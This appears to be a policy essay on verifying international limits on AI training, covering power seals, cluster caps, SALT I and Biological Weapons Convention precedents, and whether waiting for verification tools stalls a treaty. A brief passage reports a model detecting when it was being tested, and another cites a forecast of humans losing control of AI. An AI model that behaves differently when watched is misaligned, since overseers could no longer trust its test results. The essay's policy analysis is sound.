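In early October more than two dozen researchers proposed a milder version. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips capable of training and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict certain operations that training needs. AI services could keep growing, but experts would first have to test whether the new chips could be made to train a model, and the older chips would need a separate limit.

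#### Sites switched off

Heat-sensing satellites should be able to show that a site with 100,000 H100s has shut down, but a meter on the power supply is more exact. Pumps, lights and ordinary servers would still draw some electricity. If an operator hid 1,000 running chips in that background, the chips would use only about 1.3 megawatts and could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ threshold in 35 days. Inspectors could prevent this by cutting power to the AI halls and sealing the breakers.

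Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT as they do now. That could work as a domestic rule, because a government can demand companies' records, but David's prediction is more realistic for an international pause.

#### Chips gathered at monitored sites

Moving chips into declared buildings, where inspectors can count and seal them, makes the other limits easier to enforce, though it limits nothing by itself. Much of the work is already done. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of IFP says large US cloud companies use around 70% of AI chips, but Janet Egan of CNAS warns that a lot of the world's compute is probably untracked already. Universities, small companies and armed forces would give up the most, since they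 would have to run their work in a building that foreigners inspect.

#### Fast links removed

Replacing the fast links between racks with slower ones would slow training while letting a site keep serving customers. Joshua Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with copper ones that carry about 100 megabytes a second. A 10-gigabyte training update would then take 100 seconds instead of 0.025 seconds. Inspectors would need to see the cables but none of the data.

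Like the traffic caps Clymer examined, this would probably not slow training much by itself. It would work best alongside a very low cap, because a single rack of 100 H100-equivalents would take nearly a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

#### A cap on very large runs

Inspectors who can count connected chips but cannot see what the chips compute have to assume that they run at full speed all year. To be sure that no cluster exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, inspectors would have to limit each one to about 3,200 H100s. A company that connected 10,000 H100s for a 30-day run would break that limit, although the run would use only about a quarter of the permitted computation.

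Better tools would remove some of this waste. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification. Checks that chips run only approved, finished models could support a pause on all training. Checks on the size of training runs are technically harder, but they would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting all effort into the first kind, because negotiators would then have no way to verify a cap on training size.

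A rule on how a company divides its compute needs even finer measurement. In the paced version of Dean and Larsen's example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. With the 6% auditing error they hope for, the true figure could be as high as 26%, which would still be a cut of more than half. But audits with that error couldn't confirm a further cut from 20% to 17%.

#### Rules on particular uses

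A ban on one use, such as letting a model order a nuclear launch, would be the least burdensome limit and the hardest to check. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts it with the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell from a model's weights and code whether it will escalate a conflict.

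Tests of the model's behavior are a weak substitute. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, so good behavior in a test may not continue afterward. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who proposes a treaty in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

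### The case for starting crude

On February 2, 2026, David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI might cause human extinction and that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted. He said one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He allowed that cheaper ways might exist, but thought the cost worth paying if necessary.

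A member then asked whether verification was technically feasible. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* records that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called it "absolutely feasible" because AI chips already have security functions that could verify their use. Krueger agreed and suggested keeping a list of approved AI systems and tracking where the chips are. But he thought stopping chip production would be more robust than setting up a complicated technical scheme, and said there was no "time to try to find the perfect solution".

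His argument depends on the judgments that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that it would probably be disastrous. Someone who accepts both can reasonably prefer a burdensome limit now to a less burdensome one in 2031. Someone who expects slower progress loses much less by waiting. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, told the same hearing that he wanted companies to prove their products safe before selling them, as drug companies do, and that he was not asking for a pause on AI.

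Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and used to head safety at the US government's AI testing center, gives a different reason to start early. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management it needs to slow down later, when it matters most. On this view, an early limit gives the world time to prepare for a stricter one.

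Crude checks also reveal little sensitive information, so they avoid most of the leakage that Daley warned about in War on the Rocks. A seal on a breaker shows that a data hall has no power without revealing what code ran there before. Governments that would refuse to let a rival record their network traffic might accept such a seal.

### The case against

A shutdown would be very expensive. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, worth around $600 billion at the price in MIRI's draft. If chips stay useful for five years, each idle year would waste about $120 billion of hardware, not counting the lost services. The true figure is probably lower because newer chips cost less for the same computing power, but it would still be large.

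Fist and colleagues worry that a political backlash could produce "poorly-reasoned policy measures, such as broad bans on new data centers". They want interventions to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A shutdown meets neither condition. A cap on very large training runs comes much closer, but present tools can enforce it only by limiting the size of clusters. Public support might also weaken. Rodriguez cites a finding that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they may not be willing to give up chatbots.

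Crude evidence is also ambiguous. A warm roof at a closed site might mean that the operator is cheating or that it is testing its pumps. Domestic opponents could exploit such doubts, and a government that had accepted only meters and satellites would have little other evidence to answer them with.

The most serious objection is that a blunt limit raises the reward for breaking it. Suppose an honest state has 2 million chips and its rival secretly runs 100,000. If the agreement lets each side spend 20% of its compute on research, the honest state can use 400,000 chips for research, and the secret project is a quarter as large. If the agreement switches everything off, the secret project has no competition. So the limits that are easiest for inspectors to check are also those under which an undetected violation matters most. The advantage would go to whichever government was more willing to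 cheat and better able to silence the people who knew about it.

### SALT I limited what satellites could count

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Neither country would admit inspectors, so negotiators limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could see. A silo takes many months to dig and cannot move. The agreement did not limit warheads, which fit inside missiles.

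*1972 SALT I* (1972) bound each party to rely on its own "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites and other remote sensors. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. An AI agreement could adopt similar clauses today, for instance by forbidding data centers in tunnels.

The freeze held, but competition moved to areas the freeze did not cover. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the United States concentrated on putting several warheads on each missile. Between 1970 and 1975 it installed three-warhead missiles in 550 silos, raising the warheads there from 550 to 1,650 without adding a launcher.

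The nearest equivalent for AI would be a cap on the electrical power of large data centers, since satellites cannot count the chips inside. Operators could stay under the cap and still install more efficient chips. If performance per watt kept improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart estimate, a site could do about ten times as much computation after five years on the same power.

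Ambiguous evidence also led to disputes. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account from a conservative US think tank, lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centers. American officials raised the matter in 1973 in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the two governments had created for such disputes, and by 1977 had concluded that the Soviet explanation was true. Critics continued to doubt Soviet compliance, but neither government left the agreement.

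SALT I is encouraging evidence for crude limits, with the large reservation that a few dozen hidden AI clusters might change the balance between rivals. A few dozen hidden missile silos would not have, because each side had more than enough missiles to retaliate. The arrangement also suited the two countries that owned the satellites, but *Verification*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that many states without such means found it highly unsatisfactory and preferred an international system. Countries that host other people's data centers might feel the same about an AI limit that only Washington and Beijing could check.

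### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature the same spring that SALT I was signed, and entered into force in 1975. It bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors or standing body to verify compliance. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

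The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then broke it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug organization that hid a weapons program employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States raised suspicions the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

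People who oppose unverified agreements cite this history with good reason. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and kept its promise while the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons program in history. But the convention restricts purposes rather than setting a crude limit, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and it has almost no checks. For AI, the equivalent would be an unverified ban on dangerous uses. SALT I also had weak checks, but its limits were crude enough for those checks to work.

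Adding checks to the convention later proved difficult. Governments negotiated a verification protocol for more than six years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defense and commercial secrets at risk. Checks could be similarly hard to add to an AI agreement that started without them.

### Safeguards for an early limit

Governments could reduce the risks of a crude limit with four provisions, most of which have a precedent in SALT I.

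The agreement could have a short term. SALT I was meant to last five years while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a fuller treaty. When it expired in 1977 without a successor, both governments said they would keep observing it, so the limits did not have to end with the term. AI changes faster than missiles did, so a one-year term would be easier to defend than a five-year one.

The limit could also be set well below the dangerous level, with a margin that depends on how long the agreement lasts. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that better algorithms halve this figure every year. By the end of a one-year agreement, the dangerous amount would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors might undercount a run by half, the cap should be 2.5 × 10²⁵. A three-year agreement would need a cap of about 6 × 10²⁴, a quarter as high, to allow for two more years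 of progress. Shorter agreements therefore allow larger training runs.

Reviews could happen automatically, on fixed dates and after certain events, so neither government could block one by refusing to meet. If a method of recomputing answers survived a hostile test, the review could let inspected sites resume serving customers under that method. If a closed site drew unexplained power, the review could require a visit within days. A standing commission like the one under SALT I could handle such questions privately, before they became public accusations.

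Finally, each government could have a right to withdraw. SALT I required six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that had threatened the country's supreme interests. Notice was useful then because silos took a long time to build. A switched-off data center might restart within days, so an AI agreement would have to keep the seals and inspectors in place until the notice expired. Ending maintenance of chip factories, as Krueger proposes, would be much harder to reverse, which would make governments less tempted to quit but more reluctant to join.

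## Does requiring readiness first mean indefinite delay?

A government that insists on finished verification tools before it accepts a limit may be cautious, or it may not want the limit at all. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the tools are missing either way. A critic of the gate could argue that the motive hardly matters:

1. The limit cannot begin until the tools are ready.
2. Neither government has defined "ready".
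3. Nobody has a duty to pay for the tools or finish them.
4. AI keeps advancing, so the tools have to do more each year.
5. The limit may therefore never begin.

The conclusion is only that the limit may never begin. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that both governments certify the tools. The average wait is then five years, and there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that they still haven't certified them after five years. If the yearly chance is one in ten, that figure rises to 59%. The charge of indefinite delay is strongest if nothing is raising the yearly chance.

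### Testing the charge

Few published roadmaps formally require readiness first, but several influential people hold that view. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI systems were speeding up their own development, and discussed a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's condition for pausing, which was that several leading labs in several countries stop on the same terms and that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped". *Skynet scenario*, from the German technology news site Heise, quotes Anthropic as saying, "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told the podcast host Liron Shapira that after a deadly AI incident Trump would have to make sure China stopped, and that "today we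 do not have the verification technology" to do that confidently.

The best answer is that only a limit between rivals has to wait for verification. IFP thinks the United States could enforce domestic rules today through the threat of legal action, though it warns that this might put American companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's position has also moved. In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", although no system for verifying a pause existed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he was not asking for a halt to training and wanted companies to set standards voluntarily because laws take time. In November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added principles for US legislation.

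A domestic limit faces an obstacle unrelated to verification. On December 1, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described Trump in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has defined readiness or adopted any of the figures engineers have proposed, such as Clymer's target of accounting for more than 95% of a site's computation. Officials could answer that they cannot define readiness until they know which limit they want. That is a fair reason for a short delay. Writing down a provisional limit and standard would take months at most, and the two governments could revise both later.

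Nobody has a duty to finish the verification tools. They could still be finished, and companies may pay for some of the work because customers want proof of which model answered them. But a company can drop a project that no longer suits it. Anthropic released FlashProve in November as unmaintained research code.

The moving-target premise is the most technical, and it is partly right. Better algorithms make it possible to reach the same capability with fewer hidden chips, so a search good enough in 2026 would not be good enough in 2030. Daley adds in War on the Rocks that models can gain abilities without a new training run by using more computation on each answer, so a cap on training will gradually become a poorer limit on what models can do.

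Some checks don't have to change as AI advances. Inspectors don't need to recompute more answers as a site's traffic grows, and a seal on a power breaker works whatever algorithm the chips would have run. Other checks do become outdated, but governments can certify them against today's threshold, start the limit, and tighten them at scheduled reviews. AI will still be changing in 2031, so the need to keep improving the checks is a poor reason to delay the limit.

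Conditions without deadlines can go unmet for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a working monitoring network, but thirty years after it opened for signature, it still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The remaining obstacle is political, so finishing the monitoring tools did not remove it. An AI treaty could stall in the same way even if engineers met every target.

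### The case for the gate

IFP writes that, if nuclear arms control is a guide, the ability to verify agreements is "often necessary for parties to enter into them in the first place". The argument for requiring readiness first is that a limit nobody can check invites cheating, falls hardest on those who comply, and can discredit later agreements.

The Soviet biological weapons program is good evidence that states will cheat on a limit nobody can check, but the SALT I freeze held with crude checks. IFP accepts that intrusive checks would probably work for AI today, but objects that without better tools, pacing AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". A government could oppose an early limit for that reason without expecting anyone to cheat.

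American skeptics most often argue that limits would burden those who comply. According to The Indian Express, Amodei insists that any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market US think tank R Street, supports continued talks because they don't oblige either country to hold back "at the risk of a competitor not reciprocating".

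The burden depends on how much the honest state slows down. Kokotajlo's team expects that having a tenth of the computing power would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, so a cheating state with a secret project of that size would make about two months' progress in a year. An honest state running at half speed would make six months' progress and pull further ahead. If it stopped completely, it would lose about two months of its lead each year, so a six-month lead would last about three years. The estimate comes from people who want a deal, and it would not hold if the cheating state also used its declared chips in secret. Still, it suggests the burden is much lighter under a short, partial slowdown than under a long freeze.

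It is harder to establish whether a broken agreement discredits later ones. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, but the two countries signed the INF Treaty seven years later and new protocols on nuclear testing in 1990. Those agreements included far more inspection, so distrust may have made agreements more demanding without making them impossible. A change of Soviet leadership also helped. Failed appeals can do damage too. Heise recalls that more than a thousand people from research and business called for a mandatory pause in an open letter in March 2023, and that no pause followed. It suggests that Anthropic's appeal could also fail.

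Some opposition to limits would remain however much verification tools improved. R Street, for example, objects to the metrics themselves, warning officials to avoid "binding commitments, and verifiable metrics" in the talks with China.

### Readiness dates against AI forecasts

If serious work begins in January 2027 and takes two to four years, the tools would be ready between January 2029 and January 2031. Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI systems can do AI research without people.

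*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast published on November 27, includes both a fast forecast and a slow one. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that full automation of AI research will come in 2027, a year earlier than the median he gave when he discussed Plan A. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, though he may mean automation of all work, in which case he would presumably expect AI research to be automated sooner. Between these forecasts are the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who have said 2028, and a simple METR model, published in February, that predicts 99% automation in about 2032. Wiblin cites a later METR report as evidence that full automation is possible as soon as 2027.

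In the table, waiting is harmless if the tools arrive at least two years early, which leaves time for a treaty's first round of inspections. It is harmful if they arrive with less margin or slightly late. It defeats the purpose if the research is automated and progress speeds up sharply before the limit begins.

| Forecast of automated AI research | Tools ready January 2029 | Tools ready January 2031 |
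|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (Kokotajlo) | A year late: probably fatal | Three years late: fatal |
| During 2028 (company leaders) | Up to a year late: costly, perhaps fatal | Two to three years late: probably fatal |
| About 2032 (METR's model) | Three years early: harmless | About a year early: costly |
| 2040 (Erdil) | Eleven years early: harmless | Nine years early: harmless |

A later start changes the figures in both columns. If serious work begins in January 2028, the slower program finishes in January 2032, with no margin left even under METR's model.

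Whether delay is fatal depends on what happens after automation. Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration, and thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. IFP says full automation might only keep the present trend going, and notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. If progress stayed on trend, a limit that began a year late would still be worth having.

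A government should also not plan around a single date. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts a bit less than 30% on full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, roughly twice its writer's previous figure. By that estimate, even if every verification tool were finished on schedule in January 2029, there would be a nearly 30% chance that limits dependent on those tools would come too late. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but he sees a 10–20% chance that AI systems will improve themselves explosively on existing hardware within the next three years, before a four-year program would be finished.

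Suppose that dangerous AI arriving before the gate opens would be as bad as a rival gaining a decisive lead by cheating on a crude limit, and that the crude limit has no other drawbacks. Waiting is then the better choice only if decisive cheating is the more likely outcome. With Redwood's figure, someone who favors the gate has to believe that a crude limit would carry more than about a 30% chance of decisive cheating. The case for the gate is stronger than this comparison suggests, because a crude limit has serious drawbacks even when everybody complies.

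The comparison also assumes that both governments would sign a crude limit. If neither would, there is no limit for the gate to delay. Much of the disagreement about gates is about whether they would sign. Krueger was addressing people who might act when he told Canadian legislators that there was no time to find a perfect solution. Negotiators who expect no treaty see the verification tools as the only part of the problem that anyone can work on now.

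### Do tools bring agreement closer?

Requiring verification tools to be ready before a limit takes effect could weaken the effort to build them. A company that dislikes the limit gains from every month of delay and loses nothing by it. The companies with the most relevant hardware and expertise are the ones a limit would bind. MIRI's draft reverses this incentive by keeping unverified chips switched off.

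The evidence so far is thin and points both ways. Amodo dates the start of the verification field to a paper published a month before GPT-3's release in 2020. After more than six years without a scheduled limit, the field has produced some pilots but is still very small. But Heise reported that Anthropic planned to advance research on systems for a global pause, and FlashProve appeared five months later. One company that wanted verification first did put engineers on part of it, though it may have done so anyway, for customers. Nvidia introduced its tracking software while Congress was debating a mandate, which is at least consistent with a pending rule speeding up the development of such tools.

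The arms control record suggests that verification tools help leaders reach an agreement faster once they want one, but do little to make them want it. Daley writes in War on the Rocks, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." The Joint Verification Experiment was quick because the measuring cable already existed, but it began only once both leaders wanted an answer.

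Governments also reach agreements without any verification, usually where they give up little. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites the 2024 understanding that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It classes the new US-China AI dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding without restraining either country's AI development. Before the November summit, according to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, a further step that may be closer to tool-building.

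Several people who know Washington expect the demand for a limit to arrive suddenly. Harris told Shapira that he expects a deadly incident, followed by a direct deal between Trump and Xi, because a treaty would need Senate ratification. Wiblin thinks it would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack to change Trump's mind or win a veto-proof majority. He suggests that willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater than it is today, and wants people to draft legislation now for that moment. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* applies the same reasoning to verification tools, arguing that research done in advance "could make all the difference" if leaders decided to act in a hurry.

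If these people are right, formally requiring verification tools to be ready first is a bad way to prepare for a sudden demand for limits. Leaders who had promised to wait for certified tools might have none when the shock came, and would need a crude limit that nobody had written.

### Five tests for a real condition

A condition that someone intends to meet has features that a stall usually lacks.

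- **A written acceptance test.** It states how large a violation the checks must catch, how often, how soon, and with how many false alarms.
- **A budget** that covers the prototypes and the attacks on them.
- **An owner** whose job is to deliver the tools and who has to explain any delay.
- **A date** by which the governments must decide whether the tools have passed.
- **A fallback limit** that begins on that date if the tools have failed.

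The acceptance test needs the most care because its standard determines how long testing takes. Suppose the governments require 95% confidence that a check catches at least 95% of violations. Attackers would have to stage 59 violations and the check would have to catch every one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At two weeks per attempt, this would take more than two years at one test site and about seven months at four. If the standard drops to 90% of violations, 29 successes are enough. If it rises to 99%, the check would need 299, which would take nearly three years at four sites. A slightly higher standard can therefore add years, and a written test lets everyone see that delay when somebody proposes the change.

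A treaty can discourage delay by including a fallback, a stricter limit that applies if the verification tools are not ready on time. Suppose a treaty would ban training above 10²⁶ FLOP from January 2029 if a joint panel had certified the workload checks by then. If it had not, the treaty would limit every cluster to 3,200 connected H100s, too few to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Companies that wanted larger clusters would then have a strong reason to get the checks finished. But the fallback has to be one that governments would really impose, or everyone will expect them to postpone the date. Limits imposed before the tools exist can also do serious harm. The downsides that Scher and colleagues list for their own agreement include the loss of the American lead, the possible leak of secrets, and costs to industry and financial markets. They recommend it anyway because they think the race is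 more dangerous.

The table applies the five tests to Anthropic's conditional promise, as CFR and Heise quote it, and to the research consortium that IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to lead alongside industry.

| Test | Anthropic's promise | IFP's consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Each lab can verify that the others have stopped, with no error rate | The consortium would write one, informed by contests in which teams try to cheat |
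| Budget | Research, with no sum | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster, and at least $84 million a year for all of CAISI's work |
| Owner | Nobody for the shared system | The consortium |
| Date | None | The consortium would set one |
| Fallback limit | None | None |

Anthropic's promise fails every test. The company could fairly reply that it cannot set a budget or a date for a verification system that has to cover its competitors in several countries. But it could publish the standard of proof it would accept and say what it would do if nobody had met that standard by a given date. Its later commitment to outside evaluators is a small fallback because it does not depend on verification between rivals, although evaluators do not limit training.

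IFP's plan does better because it would create a consortium responsible for the work, whose first job would be to decide what the tools must verify and by when. It also proposes a complete pilot data center that could run verifiable AI work at an acceptable cost, which would be a much more demanding test than separate prototypes. But the consortium does not exist, and IFP proposes no limit for the tools to verify, so a government would still have to set one. In an emergency, if a deal came before the tools were ready, IFP expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.
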